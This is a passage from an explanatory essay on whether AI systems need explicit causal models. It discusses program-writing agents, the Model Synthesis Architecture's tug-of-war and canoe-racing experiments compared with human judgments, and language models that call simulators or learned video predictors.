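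Defenders of explicit rules can reply that rules need not be exact. "Higher prices usually reduce sales" is a causal rule, and a shopkeeper can use it without a theory of each customer. A system can also use rules only for what they describe well. In *Code World Model* (2026), a program tracks the state of a visual world and a learned video model produces the images. The program could record that a glass has broken and leave the look of the fragments to the video model. This solves the problem of appearance but does not supply rules for domains where nobody can find reliable ones.

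### The cost of search

A system with explicit rules has to search for the rules and then for a plan. Language models have made the search for rules much cheaper, and testing each proposal against the records quickly eliminates bad ones. WorldCoder cost about $15 to learn Sokoban and could then choose any number of moves without calling the language model again. On DiG-bench, agents using Schema cost more than the others on early levels but less on levels 9 to 14, probably because they could reuse their programs. Overall, agents cost $3.40 per completed level with Schema and $4.00 without it.

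Planning can be hard even when the rules are good. WorldCoder could not solve Sokoban levels with five or more boxes, and Tang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding a plan rather than to mistakes in the program. Writing a program is also wasteful if the agent will hardly use it. Lehmann and colleagues therefore treat model-building as a separate decision, in which the agent judges whether a program will save enough actions to justify writing it.

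## Statistical knowledge with causal models built on demand

An agent that writes a program only when it expects to use it does not need one for every situation. Similarly, a system could keep its general knowledge in a statistical model, such as a trained language model, and build a small causal model for the question at hand. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, argues that human minds work roughly like this. In his account, long-term memory holds most knowledge implicitly, spread across many connections. People assemble the relevant parts into an explicit model when they need to reason about something, and can discard it afterwards.

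### The problem of relevance

The proposal addresses what philosophers call the frame problem, the difficulty of determining which of the countless things one knows are relevant to a question. Someone has to choose a causal model's variables before using it. The barometer model has only three, so it cannot account for a bird that has just landed on the barometer. A model of tug-of-war that includes only strength and effort cannot account for a player's stomach virus. No list of factors made in advance could cover every such case.

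Earlier research showed that small models can approximate large ones and that people plan with simplified models. According to Wong and colleagues, that research does little to explain how a mind finds the right simplification. They suggest that the mind finds it through learned associations. A person who hears about a stomach virus thinks of weakness and fatigue without searching through everything else they know, and a language model can make similar connections.

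### From a pulled muscle to a program

Wong and colleagues built a system of this kind, the Model Synthesis Architecture. It turns a description in ordinary language into a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so gives every possible outcome a probability. In one of their vignettes, Kay beats Avery in the first match of a tug-of-war tournament but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits Kay's pulling from then on. The system has to judge how strong the athletes are, how hard they tried and who would win a new match. It works in five steps:

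1. A language model translates each sentence into code. The news about Kay becomes a condition that Kay pulled a muscle in match 1 and beat Avery in match 1. At this point "pulled a muscle" is only a name, and the code does not yet define its effects.
2. The language model writes down relevant background knowledge in prose. For example, stronger athletes probably try harder, shoulder injuries are rare, and an injury weakens an athlete in later matches.
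3. Along with this background, the language model lists what depends on what. An athlete's pull depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury. A team's pull depends on its athletes, and the result depends on both teams' pulls. The system generates eight versions of the background and the list, has the language model score them, and keeps the best.
4. The language model writes a program that defines all these variables.
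5. A general-purpose algorithm runs the program and works out the answers.

In the program for Kay's tournament, every athlete has a 5 percent chance of pulling a shoulder muscle in any match. With effort expressed as a fraction, the rule for an athlete's pull is:

pull = strength × effort × (0.7 if the athlete has an earlier injury, 1 if not)

The last step uses rejection sampling. The program randomly generates complete tournaments, with strengths, efforts, injuries and results, and discards any that contradict the vignette. If Kay is stronger than Avery in 70 percent of the remaining tournaments, the system assigns a 70 percent probability to Kay being stronger.

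A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the injury affects the answer. Suppose half of all athletes are strong and win 80 percent of their matches, while the others are weak and win 30 percent. Kay wins the first match and loses the second. If Kay was healthy throughout, then

P(Kay is strong) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.43

Now suppose that an injury after the first match lowers the chance of winning to 45 percent for a strong athlete and 15 percent for a weak one:

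P(Kay is strong) = (0.8 × 0.55) / (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.85) = 0.63

The loss counts less against Kay because the injury partly explains it.

### The Model Olympics

Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments, which they called the Model Olympics.

| Experiment | Judges | Background they read | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | Full explanation of how strength, effort and other factors affect results | 18, on tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon |
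| 2 | 80 | The same factors, named but barely explained | The same 18 sets of results |
| 3 | 20 | Brief, plus one new fact from another participant | 9, on tug-of-war and canoe racing |

The new facts in the third experiment came from a separate group of 20 people. They acted as sports commentators and wrote comments that would change their own prediction about a match, such as that an athlete had taken an energy drink or had hardly slept. The researchers selected 9 of the 81 comments, choosing ones about a single athlete.

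Each vignette came with eight questions. Three were about athletes' strength, three about their effort or shooting accuracy in a particular match, and two about the result of a new match. People answered each question with five clicks on a scale and could spread the clicks out if they were unsure. The system simulated ten participants per vignette, each with its own program. For comparison, the researchers gave the same vignettes to Llama-3.1-70B, the language model inside the system, which answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

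In all three experiments, the system's average answers generally matched people's about as well as the answers of two random halves of the participants matched each other. But participants disagreed a good deal, so this standard was fairly easy to meet. The language model alone did worse overall, with or without written reasoning. The gap was larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, and largest in the third experiment. There was no real gap for the biathlon.

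Canoe racing had almost the same causal structure as tug-of-war, but the canoe problems were new. Psychologists have published many tug-of-war problems of this type, and the language model's training data may have included them. This suggests that explicit models help most in unfamiliar cases. The language model also gave too much weight to surprising results. In one canoe vignette, an athlete whose teams had mostly lost won a single race. People still considered the athlete weak, but the language model rated the athlete as particularly strong and predicted another win.

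The system's answers were also more spread out than people's, which tended to cluster around a few values. The system gave nearly the same answers in the first two experiments, whereas people's answers about canoe racing changed more when they had to fill in the background themselves. People seem to have thought of more ways for strength and effort to matter than the system generated.

### Which stage does the work

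The same language model supplied the background knowledge in every condition, and written-out reasoning gave it a chance to use that knowledge. The advantage therefore seems to come from putting the knowledge into a program and calculating the consequences exactly. Wong and colleagues similarly conclude that language models are relatively good at finding relevant facts but relatively bad at combining them coherently.

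The comparison was not quite fair. At each stage, the system's prompts included worked examples with complete programs for other situations. When it wrote a program for canoe racing, its prompt included one for tug-of-war, which has nearly the same causal structure. The language model on its own received only the instructions that people had read. Some of the system's advantage may therefore come from causal knowledge in the examples. The system also had trouble with facts about timing, such as an injury that affects only later matches, until the researchers added an example about the order of events. A fairer test would give the language model the same examples, or even the finished causal model in words, and ask it to answer without running anything.

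The experiments also provide less evidence about causal knowledge than the word "causal" in their description suggests. People and the system had to infer hidden traits from results and forecast new matches, which requires only the right probabilities. A program with some of its arrows reversed could give the same answers, just as Graph B fitted the barometer diary. No question asked what would happen if someone intervened on a variable that has causes in the model, or what would have happened in a past match without the injury. The results therefore support coherent probabilistic models over unaided language models, but do not show that the models had to be causal.

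### Stronger language models

Llama-3.1-70B is an old model by 2026 standards. Wong and colleagues expected newer reasoning models to do better on these problems, but also to write better programs if used inside the system.

Newer models have largely caught up on pure calculation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models revise probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. One task was to identify an invented type of protein from a series of measurements. Models generally broke the rules of probability when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact answer when a formula existed, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When no formula existed, models that could write and run code came close to the right answer. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models may no longer need separate software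 to update their beliefs.

This makes the researchers' fixed sequence of steps less important, but a language model that writes a simulation to answer a question is still building a probabilistic model on demand. The protein task also specifies the possible types and measurements in advance, so it does not test whether the model can find the relevant variables by itself.

Choosing what to look at seems to be harder for language models. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with four buttons, one of which lit up red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. Players pressed buttons for a few rounds and then had to identify the unusual one. The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded in about 61 percent of games, compared with 67.8 percent for the best possible strategy. With extended reasoning, several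 language models drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did. But every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press, and the difference was significant for all but one.

Agreement with human judgments has improved more slowly. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models released up to April 2026 the tasks from 258 psychology experiments. The table compares the share of variation in people's average answers explained by the best model with the share that another sample of people would explain.

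| Type of experiment | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 59% | 93% |
| Images | 58% | 95% |
| Video | 43% | 92% |

Wu and colleagues found little sign that the mismatch between models and people arose because the models reasoned better. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73 percent, but the difference was not significant. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch on 210 everyday inferences, where eight reasoning models failed to reproduce the spread of people's answers.

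These studies tested language models by themselves, so they show that a gap remains but not that building a causal model would close it. A separate inference program has lost most of its advantage in accuracy where a strong model can reason at length and run code. It is still unclear whether such a program helps in imitating people.

### Language models that call a simulator

A program about strength and effort has a handful of variables, but many physical questions involve shapes and motion that are hard to put into words. A language model can pass such questions to a simulator. Tenenbaum describes an experiment in which people read about stacks of red and yellow blocks on a table and judged which colour would fall off more if someone bumped the table. A language model translated each description into code for a physics simulation. The results, averaged over a few translations and simulations,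 predicted people's judgments almost as well as a similar method had for pictures of blocks.

Programmers wrote the laws of physics in that simulator. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned video model instead. Suppose a video shows coloured fluids running past some sticks into containers, and the question is where the blue fluid would go without the pink stick. A language model that can interpret images works out what to change, and an image generator removes the stick from the picture. The video model then generates what happens next, and the language model reads the answer from the new video.

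This procedure carries out action and prediction, the second and third of Pearl's three steps, but skips most of the first. The new video will reflect details of the original scene that the edited picture does not show, such as how thick the fluid is, only if the video model fills them in correctly.

On counterfactual questions about fluids, simulation was 10 percentage points more accurate than written reasoning with Gemini 3 Pro and 17 points more accurate with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. Results for forecasts were mixed. On questions about the properties of bouncing balls, simulation was 27 points less accurate. This is unsurprising because the original video is better evidence of how bouncy a ball is than an invented continuation.

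Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose a method for each question from its wording and the first frame of the video. With Gemini 3 Pro, the network sent 48 percent of counterfactual questions to the simulator, compared with 28 percent of questions about properties. The combined system came close to the better method in each category and had the highest average accuracy. Gemini could not make this choice itself, and nearly always answered no when the researchers asked whether a question needed a simulation. The frame problem also arises here, because a system has to determine when building a model is worthwhile as well as what to put in it.

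The system also failed with an even smaller language model, which repeated itself without reaching an answer. Even with Gemini reading the videos, the simulator's accuracy on the fluid counterfactuals was only 54 percent when Gemini used little reasoning and 44 percent when it used more.

### Finding structure in a video predictor

Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, describe a predictor that can supply its own intermediate variables. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or small units, of internet video. Given any patches of a video, it estimates the probabilities for any other patch. The researchers then compare its predictions with and without a small change:

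- To find out how a point moves, they add a mark to the first frame and see where the mark appears in the next.
- To find out which patches belong to one object, they specify that one patch has moved and see which others move with it.
- To estimate depth, they specify a new camera position and see how far each part of the picture shifts.

Kotar and colleagues convert the results into new tokens and continue training the same network on them. They report that this improves the network's video predictions. Its motion estimates were also better than those of earlier methods. Users can control an imagined scene in new ways, for example by specifying how an object should move.

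Kotar and colleagues describe these comparisons as causal inference, but they intervene only on the network's input, and the network still answers by conditioning. If someone specifies that a shadow has moved, the network may well predict that the object casting it has moved too, although moving the lamp would shift only the shadow. The extracted variables, which describe surfaces and motion, could serve as inputs to causal rules, but they do not include rules such as "a glass breaks if it hits a stone floor".

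### The form in which knowledge is stored

The Model Synthesis Architecture fits the weak thesis and does not support the claim that general knowledge can be purely statistical, even though its long-term store is a language model trained to predict text. A language model that writes a rule by which injuries weaken athletes in later matches must already contain that information, unless the prompt supplied it. The program makes the information explicit and the inference algorithm works out its consequences, but neither creates it. The form in which a system stores causal information is still in dispute.

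The strong thesis requires separate rules, and the temporary program has them. Someone could change the effect of an injury from 0.7 to 0.5 without changing anything else in the program. Nobody has shown that the language model's weights contain such a separate rule. A supporter of the strong thesis could make the weaker claim that reasoning requires separate rules even if storage does not.

Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence against even that claim. They had a language model write more than 10,000 scenarios about sport, healthcare and other subjects, with a probabilistic program for each. They ran the programs and trained two small language models to give the same answers directly. After training, the models' answers were much closer to the programs', including on patterns of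 evidence not seen in training, and agreed better with people's. Explicit models were useful for producing the training data, but the trained networks could answer questions of this type without writing or running a program.

Zhang and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct answers were further from the programs' answers than those of one of the small models before training. This is weak evidence of which model reasons better, because the programs' answers depend on assumptions, such as how much effort varies, and Gemini's answers may rest on different but equally reasonable ones.

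A defender of the denial could interpret the Model Synthesis Architecture differently. Perhaps the language model only retrieves words that often occur together, such as "energy drink" and "extra energy", and the causal structure comes from the program's format, which requires each variable to be a function of others. The worked examples in the prompts make this more plausible, because they show the language model what such functions look like.

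The format requires a direction for every dependency but cannot ensure that the direction is right. A program in which falling barometers cause storms would still run, and Wong and colleagues checked only whether a finished program ran and gave answers. If the system usually gets the direction right, that information must come from the language model or the examples. Retrieval may well work by association, but the retrieved knowledge has to include causal content.

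Researchers could test the opposing reading with rules that contradict familiar associations. For example, they might tell the system that energy drinks make athletes sleepy in a certain league. A system that relied on common word pairings would tend to write the usual rule anyway. One that could use causal information flexibly would reverse that rule and leave the rules about strength and injuries unchanged. They could then ask what would happen if the organisers banned energy drinks, a question about an intervention that the Model Olympics did not include.
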